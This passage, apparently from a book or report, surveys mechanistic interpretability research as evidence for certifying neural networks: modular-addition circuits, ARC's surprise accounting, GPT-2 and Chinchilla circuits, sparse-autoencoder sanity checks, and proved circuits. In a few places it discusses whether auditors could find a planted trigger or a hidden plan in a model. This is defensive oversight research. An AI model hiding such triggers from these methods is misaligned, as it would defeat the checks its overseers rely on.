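Attribution graphs explain part of one answer at a time. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a much fuller explanation of a far simpler network, which had learned to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37. The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised these. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

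Nanda and colleagues found that the network does addition by rotation. It first turns each number a into the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), which mark a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so that going up by 113 returns to the same point after k full turns. The attention heads and neurons then combine the values for a and b in accordance with two identities from school trigonometry:

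cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives the point for a + b. For each possible answer c, the output weights then compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens here only if c equals a + b modulo 113, so the correct answer always scores highest.

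With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by adding the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with four kinds of evidence. Activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased, mostly at a handful of frequencies, each corresponding to one value of k. The weights between the neurons and the output closely matched ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Activity along the matching directions in the neurons followed the two addition identities, which accounted for 93 to 98 percent of its variation. Finally, 433 of the 512 neurons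 mostly followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

The last kind of evidence came from ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. When the researchers kept only those five frequencies, its error fell by 70 percent, so the rest of the output had been mostly noise. The network did worse than random guessing when they removed only the ten directions from the neurons' activity.

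Training produced an orderly mechanism that no one had designed, and researchers recovered it. This is good evidence for the second step of the interpretability reply, at least in one small case. But a certifier would not have needed the explanation, since a computer can check all 12,769 inputs directly. Nanda and colleagues also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with one task and one circuit.

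An explanation of one network may not fit another that does the same task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other researchers found that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for modular addition. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the trigonometric method also appears in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

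Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed harder to explain, because their activity was spread over all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong analysis. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by these exponents, the activity fell into a few frequencies, and they found that the network was adding the exponents. A network that looks disorganised may therefore have a simple mechanism that a different analysis would reveal.

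### Probes and steering

Some widely used methods work with a network's activations without explaining its computation. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers start with a component and try to work out what it does, from approaches in which they start with a concept and look for it in the network.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property from a network's activations. To build one for the runway detector described earlier, researchers would collect images with and without snow, record the activations for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about snow. This doesn't show that the detector uses that information to find runways, because a probe finds correlations, not causes. In the modular addition network, a probe on the 512 neurons could give the correct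 sum nearly every time, since the network's own output is close to a weighted sum of those neurons, but it would not reveal the circles or cosines involved in computing the answer.

Steering changes a property, such as politeness, instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers first find a direction for the property, for instance by subtracting the average activations on rude text from those on polite text. They then add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. If the replies become more polite, the direction influences the model's behaviour. But researchers still don't know which earlier features normally produce activity in that direction, or how later layers turn it into words.

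Researchers can use the same intervention to test an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues did this when they reversed the features for "ends in 6" and checked whether the answer changed as their proposed circuit predicted. Steering alone doesn't test such a prediction, so it cannot show a certifier which parts of a network fulfil a requirement or how those parts might fail.

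## How much of a network has been explained so far?

The third step of the interpretability reply is that an account of a network can become complete and checkable. Completeness depends on depth, which is how fully an explanation covers one behaviour, and breadth, which is how much of the network's behaviour it covers. The explanation of the modular addition network does well on both, but that network has only one behaviour. In language models, researchers have so far either explained one behaviour in some detail or described many in little detail.

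### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how completely very small networks can be explained. In January 2026 it released a collection of them, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each, as test cases for complete understanding. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but have not succeeded.

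ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these takes a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to point to the smaller one. It has ten weights and two neurons, and it reads the numbers one after the other. ARC also wrote an ideal version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. The first number sets the two neurons to p and q:

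p = ReLU(x₀)  q = ReLU(−x₀)

The second number then changes them to p′ and q′:

p′ = ReLU(−p + q + x₁)  q′ = ReLU(p − q − x₁)

The network gives the first position a score of p′ − q′ and the second position a score of q′ − p′, and chooses the position with the higher score. For the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons start at 3 and 0 and change to 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. The network is right for every pair because p − q always equals x₀, which makes the two scores x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

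The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but its weights are not exactly 1 or −1. The second score minus the first is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. If every pair of numbers is a point on a plane, the possible combinations of active neurons divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, the difference always has the right sign and the network makes no mistakes. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes from one position to the other. The network would be perfect there only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and ARC found that they match to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line that is very slightly tilted from the correct one, and it gets a pair wrong if the point falls between the two lines.

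The error rate follows from the size of the tilt. Near 45 degrees, changing a line's slope by 1/2,048 turns it by half that amount, or 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one such sliver in each of the two wedges, which makes 1/2,048 of a radian in total. ARC draws its test numbers from a normal distribution, for which all directions from the origin are equally likely, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle:

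(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network.

Such an explanation would give a certifier most of what the runway detector's certifier wanted. It identifies and quantifies the failures, which occur only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05 percent. It also predicts the network's performance under other conditions. If all the pairs were that close, the network would get about half of them wrong.

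### Surprise accounting

ARC has a definition of full understanding that does not depend on whether a person finds an explanation satisfying. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) measures how surprising a fact remains once someone has explained it, and adds the cost of any coincidences in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

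The unit of surprise is the bit. A fair coin landing heads gives one bit of surprise, and n heads in a row give n bits.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. Without any explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit of explanation, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, and the total falls to about 107. The complete explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, and either a statement or its negation is always true. Confirming this takes 23 yes-or-no checks on the gates and leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

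ARC applied the same method to the network with ten weights:

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 bits |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four error-free wedges | 4 bits |
| That a₀ and a₁ match to one part in 2,048 in each of the other two wedges | 22 bits |
| **Total** | **40 bits** |

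The last check adds a lot of surprise because it involves two matches to one part in 2,048, each as unlikely as 11 heads in a row. Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, since the calculated error rate is almost exact.

ARC judges whether 40 bits is low enough by comparing it with the amount of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. This amount can also be expressed in bits, based on how unlikely the trained weights would be to occur by chance. An explanation amounts to full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than this amount. Any coincidences in the explanation are then ones that training had to bring about. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal to get such good results.

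That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the count of bits depends on what the alternatives were. The OR gate, for example, takes one bit only if the choice was between OR and AND. But the definition excludes explanations that merely list what a network does. ARC explained the ten-weight network largely by checking its wedges one at a time. The number of such regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so a list of them would soon take more bits than the weights. Since training cannot have applied more selection than the weights can hold, the list would not count as full understanding.

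The network with 32 weights handles lists of three numbers and is 98.5 percent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to reduce the number of checks, and is less certain that it fully understands the network. Its researchers learned enough to write a version by hand that is 99.99 percent accurate.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, handles lists of ten numbers and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC found that a few of its neurons have clear functions. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with the maximum of all the numbers so far, or of all but one. Maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task because the maximum of a list falls to the second-largest value only when the largest number is left out. ARC built a network by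 hand that computes all ten of these maxima and reaches 99 percent accuracy.

But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so they are hard to study separately. ARC's descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors become more serious for more complex neurons. Because ARC had no way to deal with these errors, it could not use its partial account to estimate the network's accuracy as well as it could by running the network on random lists.

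The modular addition network is much larger than ARC's network but has been explained much more fully, so a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. Addition on a clock has a compact formula, which the addition network uses almost throughout. ARC's network may have learned a patchwork of rules that has no short description, or it may have a simple mechanism that nobody has recognised yet, as was once true of multiplication modulo a prime.

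### Single behaviours in language models

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 117 million weights. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how it completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared before. A second group uses this signal to turn a third group's attention away from "John", and the third group copies the remaining name to the output.

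Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the difference between its scores for the two names. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". They then replaced the activity of each head outside the circuit with that head's average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The difference fell to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the performance, which is how they measure its faithfulness.

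A circuit can do well on this test and still be incomplete. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one, either copy alone will look like a full explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group with the same function. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original difference. A circuit that reproduces most of the model's behaviour under normal conditions can therefore perform very differently from the model once certain heads are removed from both.

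A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit, so an auditor who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it. It was the worse explanation, however, because removing heads at random easily showed that it was incomplete. It lacked the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer, which may be why its score was higher.

The explanation also leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues didn't study what these contribute, but the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first layer is disabled.

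Even so, the circuit helped the researchers predict a failure. Since the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, they expected that repeating the other name as well would cause errors. When they added a sentence in the middle saying, for instance, that Mary had a good day, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new findings can be compared with the known circuit.

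A year later, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They studied how the model finds the letter, A to D, that goes with the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it knows which answer is right. Matching an answer to its letter is harder for language models than it sounds. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights scored 32 percent when it could give the text of the answer, but only 26 percent, about the same as guessing, when it had to give the letter.

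The tools worked on the larger model. Of about 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80 percent of the direct push towards the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activity of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

Lieberum and colleagues then looked more closely at a group of attention heads that pick out the correct letter. An attention head compares a list of numbers called a query with another list, called a key, at each earlier token, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match best. The researchers could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that the three dimensions stood for a position in a list, such as "second item", and wrote a short program that describes the heads in those terms.

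If the guess were right, the description should still work with other labels. It still worked after the researchers changed the line breaks and removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the probability the model gives to the right answer. Part of what the dimensions encode must be specific to the usual four letters. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

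Lieberum and colleagues found such details difficult to capture in a program, and they expect the details to matter for unusual inputs, such as a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D. They also left some of their results on ordinary questions unexplained. For instance, the two components with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller effect when the researchers included all the components' indirect influences.

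### Broad coverage of large models

Sparse autoencoders offer much more breadth, because they are meant to describe everything a layer represents, whatever the task. One way to measure what they miss is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model on that. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-2 small lost 10 percent of its performance with an autoencoder trained on text for one particular task, and 40 percent with one trained on general text.

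The GPT-4 result does not mean that 90 percent of the model is unexplained, because predictions improve slowly as computing power increases. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power can still do much of what the larger one does. But the larger model's additional abilities likely include some of those that most worry a certifier, and the reconstruction may have lost them.

Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that much of the autoencoders' error is predictable from the original activations rather than random noise, which suggests that autoencoders systematically miss some kinds of structure. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but take more compute to train. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one feature for each example in the data would explain nothing.

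Even a perfect reconstruction would leave the mechanisms unexplained. Attribution graphs explain some of them but lose accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model matched the original model's next token on only half of their test prompts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports an independent attempt in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, where its best replacement model reached 59 percent.

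Graphs also cover less behaviour than they seem to. Researchers can draw one for almost any prompt, but to explain a type of behaviour, they would have to show that the same mechanism appears across many prompts and find the prompts where it does not.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) takes a different approach to studying a network broadly. It introduces the Jacobian lens, named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens estimates how activations affect what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Researchers can then identify concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it has not yet mentioned them.

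Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information in the brain available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

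If the comparison holds, the lens could be very useful to an auditor, because a plan that requires deliberate reasoning might pass through the J-space. But the lens covers only a small part of the network. The technology vendor Apolo says the J-space accounts for just a few percent of the variation in the activations. This figure does not measure how much the lens explains, since a small share of the variation can still matter a great deal to behaviour. However, the lens misses automatic processing, where one would expect to find a planted trigger or a habit that the model cannot describe. It also shows which concepts are available to the model, but not the algorithm that works on them.

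### How far this supports the third step

These results measure different things, and none is the percentage of a network explained. One is the share of a score that a circuit preserves, another is a comparison with a model trained with less computing power, and a third is how often two models choose the same word. A high value on one measure is little evidence of a high value on the others, so the 87 percent for GPT-2 and the 59 percent for a replacement model don't show a decline.

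However, the third step requires an account of everything that matters for the behaviour in question, not of the whole network, so depth is more important than breadth. The language-model studies fall short even on the behaviours they examined. The GPT-2 circuit failed its hardest completeness test on the sentences it was meant to explain, and the account of Chinchilla's letter heads weakened when the labels changed. Both explanations were least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, where a certifier would rely on them most.

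These studies can't show that a complete account is impossible, because few people have tried to produce one. ARC thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. It also argues that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully must first be able to understand networks like these. A certifier concerned with one property might not need to meet ARC's demanding standard, as long as the unexplained parts of the network could not affect that property.

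The third step depends on progress that researchers have not yet made. ARC expects that explaining its 432-weight network would require a largely automatic method that combines the analysis of features with the exhaustive checks that worked on smaller networks. It calls this "a formidable research challenge". Chinchilla has about 160 million times as many weights as that network.

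## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is right?

The third step of the interpretability reply also requires that outsiders can check an explanation. A certifier cannot accept an explanation just because it sounds plausible, since people easily see patterns in a network's activity that do not describe what it computes.

An explanation of a neuron that fits one collection of text may not fit another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model from Google. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked what particular songs mean, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events on a given date, and among sentences from novels, they described people taking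 things out of pockets and bags. The neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text.

In a study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and 82 percent of those that most strongly activated a random direction, compared with 14 percent of sets drawn at random. The study gives two main reasons for these misleading patterns. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of English, and BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several datasets.

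Researchers studying image networks had a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led to a decision. Adebayo and colleagues tested these maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. A map that hardly changes after this replacement cannot be showing what the network learned, and some popular methods produced such maps.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

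Researchers judge a circuit by three main standards. It is faithful if it behaves like the whole network after they disable everything outside it. It is complete if it includes everything that can contribute to the behaviour, and minimal if every part is necessary.

Suppose the runway detector has three parts. A and B both detect the painted stripes, and C detects hangars. The network outputs "runway" if A or B is active, regardless of C.

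| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No, B can take over | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes, each matters when the other is off |
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | No, C never matters |

A circuit containing only part A gives the same answer as the network on every image, but it fails the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small. When A is disabled in both, the circuit finds no runways, while the network still finds them through part B. An engineer who trusted the circuit might disable A to stop a false report, but the report would continue.

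Minimality is harder to pin down. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of it, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The network has six parts:

v₁ = x₂  v₂ = v₃ = x₁  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂  v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six parts with ⊕. Equal values cancel out, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. Several circuits have this same output:

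| Circuit | How far it is minimal |
|---|---|
| All six parts | At least one part, v₁, is indispensable, but v₆ is not |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | No single part can go, but v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| v₂, v₄ | No part or group of parts can go, but a smaller circuit exists |
| v₁ | No smaller circuit exists |

A search that removes one part at a time could stop with v₁, v₂ and v₃ left, which would wrongly suggest that x₁ matters. The last two circuits in the table share no parts, yet both match the network on every input.

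### What the tests can miss

Ablating everything outside a circuit can show that the circuit is sufficient, but not that the researchers have described its parts correctly.

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, also tests the description. Suppose researchers claim that part A of the runway detector registers only whether stripes are present. They run the network on one striped image but replace A's activity with its activity on another. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. If the detector now puts the runway in the wrong place, A must also carry information about where the stripes are. The test can only catch claims that leave something out. If researchers claim that A uses every detail of the image, no two images count as equivalent, so there is nothing to swap and the claim passes automatically.

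Researchers can also try a method on a problem whose answer they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four leading types of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then checked how many of the known directions each type found.

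When all features were equally common, one type found 99.9 percent of them. The other three found almost none (one recovered 3 of 3,200), although their reconstructions accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, but the best found 43 percent of the features and the rest only 7 to 9 percent. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is bad for a certifier, because a hidden trigger would probably be a rare feature. But the artificial features were random directions that occurred independently, and the features of a real network may be easier or harder to find.

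For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped ones. In some, they fixed the directions of the features at random. In others, they fixed at random which inputs activate each feature, apart from a threshold. A third version could adjust its directions, but only to within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, language models with roughly 2 and 8 billion weights, handicapped autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on the standard measures:

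| Measure | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching features to given concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction that turns 37 degrees towards a true feature reaches a similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match, so this version can still learn a good deal in training. The comparison shows that high scores on these measures are poor evidence that ordinary autoencoders have found the right features, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing.

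Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each autoencoder, another language model described 100 features, then used the descriptions to judge which words in new texts would activate each feature. In the largest Pythia model, the descriptions worked about as well for random weights as for trained ones. The descriptions did little better than chance in a control where the same word had a different random representation each time it appeared. In the smaller models, the trained weights had a clearer advantage.

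Heap and colleagues suggest that a network with random weights may preserve structure already present in the real text it receives. One difference they found was that features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, whereas features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. An explanation such as "responds to the word *runway*" can be accurate for a feature in a random network without describing anything the network learned.

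### Many explanations for one network

Like the toy network with two different minimal circuits, other small networks can have several circuits that reproduce their answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its answers perfectly. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activity. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

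The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had only one. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

Some of these circuits may be overlapping pieces of one redundant mechanism, because Méloux and colleagues required a circuit only to reproduce the network's answers, not to be complete. They acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects this should have to show why. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a real case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right, though each appeared to be a valid explanation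 of the same model.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone with practical aims may not need a unique explanation, as long as the explanation makes good predictions and helps to control the network. This is partly true for a certifier, who does not need to know which of two explanations is right if both make the same predictions for every condition in which the system will operate. But if they disagree about which cue the runway detector uses, they may predict different results in the desert, and the certifier has to know which to believe.

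Researchers often test a proposed algorithm by looking for a causal abstraction, a match between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations that still holds under intervention. They choose a step and find where the network carries it out by using an alignment map, a function that translates between activations and the algorithm's variables. Then, in both the algorithm and the network, they give that step the value it would have for a different input. If the two keep giving the same answers, the researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

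Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test cannot distinguish between algorithms if the map can be any reversible function. Under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task then passes the test for every algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has activations that produce it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore work out the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network give that answer, in which case researchers would be attributing the map's computation to the network.

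The proof shows only that such a map exists, and finding one in practice might have been impossible. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, using the task in which GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name. Their algorithm identifies which of two names appears twice and outputs the other. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, even on sentences the researchers had not used to train the map. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the algorithm matched it nearly perfectly from the start.

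Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, came close to a perfect match only once that model was fully trained. The test is therefore informative if networks store information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. A certifier could at least try each method on a network with random weights, and reject any that finds the same algorithm there.

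Researchers also disagree about what counts as an illusion. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that intervening on part of the activations can switch on pathways that the network doesn't normally use, so that a successful intervention misrepresents how the network works. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that even intuitive, desirable explanations can be illusions under that definition, and attributes the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also defend their explanation by arguing that it still predicts and controls behaviour. That may be enough for steering a model, but a certifier tracing a failure needs to know which pathway the network really uses.

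### How to choose between explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for reasons to prefer one explanation to another. They first require any mechanistic explanation to concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. They then list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

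An explanation's accuracy is the probability it assigns to the data it was fitted to, and its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later data. The difference matters in certification because researchers can adjust an explanation until it fits every known test. Lieberum and colleagues' account of Chinchilla's letter heads was accurate for questions with answers labelled A to D, but much less fruitful, because it worked poorly with other letters.

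A good explanation should also be hard to vary, which means that nobody can easily adjust it to fit inconvenient results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with a score for an explanation E:

score(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

The first term is the logarithm of the accuracy, and k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. Someone could make the account of Chinchilla fit each new set of labels by adding a special rule, but each rule would add complexity and wouldn't help with the next set.

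This score is the negative of the total surprise in ARC's surprise accounting if k(E) is the explanation's surprise in bits and the logarithm has base 2. The score depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several measures that can rank the same explanations differently.

*Evaluating Explanations: An Explanatory Virtues Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out virtues, or qualities that make an explanation good, and finds that current methods often neglect simplicity, the ability to account for many observations together, and general laws about neural networks. The paper compares four methods and judges that compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a bound on a network's performance, take many of the virtues into account. The framework can help a certifier compare two explanations, but it sets no threshold at which the better one is good enough.

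### Circuits with guarantees

Two research groups responded in 2026 to doubts about circuits by proving properties of the circuits. One problem they address is that a circuit can change when researchers replace a few of the examples used to find it, even with examples that mean the same. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) guarantee that this will not happen within a stated limit. They run an existing circuit-finding method many times, each time after deleting random examples from the full dataset. A component is included in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, excluded if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise left undecided.

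If p is the chance of deleting each example, the decisions hold for any combination of up to r additions, removals or replacements, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

For instance, p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95 give r = 5. Each run leaves out all of any five given examples with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so changing them can affect at most 41 percent of the runs. A component that appeared in 95 percent of the runs would still appear in a majority, at least 54 percent. Because the researchers estimate these shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

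The method works on fairly large networks because it only requires running the circuit-finding program repeatedly. Anani and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small and to three image networks with roughly 25 to 90 million weights. On images unlike those used to find the circuits, the certified circuits were up to 56 percent more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41 percent fewer neurons. A certified circuit for crocodiles kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds. But a stable circuit can still be wrong. If nearly every crocodile photograph also showed water, a neuron that responds to water could appear in almost every run and receive the same guarantee.

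Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with the network across a continuous region of inputs. They combine the network and the circuit into a single network, so that both receive the same image. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs, then checks that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, however the pixels vary within a small range. The researchers remove parts of the circuit one at a time and restore any part whose removal makes the proof fail.

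They compared these circuits with ones found by checking agreement only on sample images. The table gives the average number of parts in each kind of circuit. All the proved circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region, and the last column shows how often the circuits found from samples did too.

| Network's task | Parts in the network | Proved circuit | Circuit from samples | Samples-based circuits that held |
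|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 72 filters | 19.2 | 16.5 | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 28.9 | 27.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 12.6 | 19.2% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 6.8 | 5.8 | 9.5% |

The values given to the disabled parts also mattered. When Hadad and colleagues let those parts take any values possible within the region, instead of zero or an average, circuits found by ordinary ablation stayed within the tolerance only 33 to 63 percent of the time. They also found circuits of similar size that they could prove stayed within the tolerance for all those values.

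These guarantees certify that a circuit matches a model, not that the model is safe. If the taxiing network would steer an aircraft onto the grass, a faithful circuit would do the same, and the proof would still hold. The proof also doesn't explain what the circuit's parts do. But it could support a safety argument by showing that engineers who analyse the smaller circuit are not missing anything important elsewhere in the network, at least for inputs within the region.

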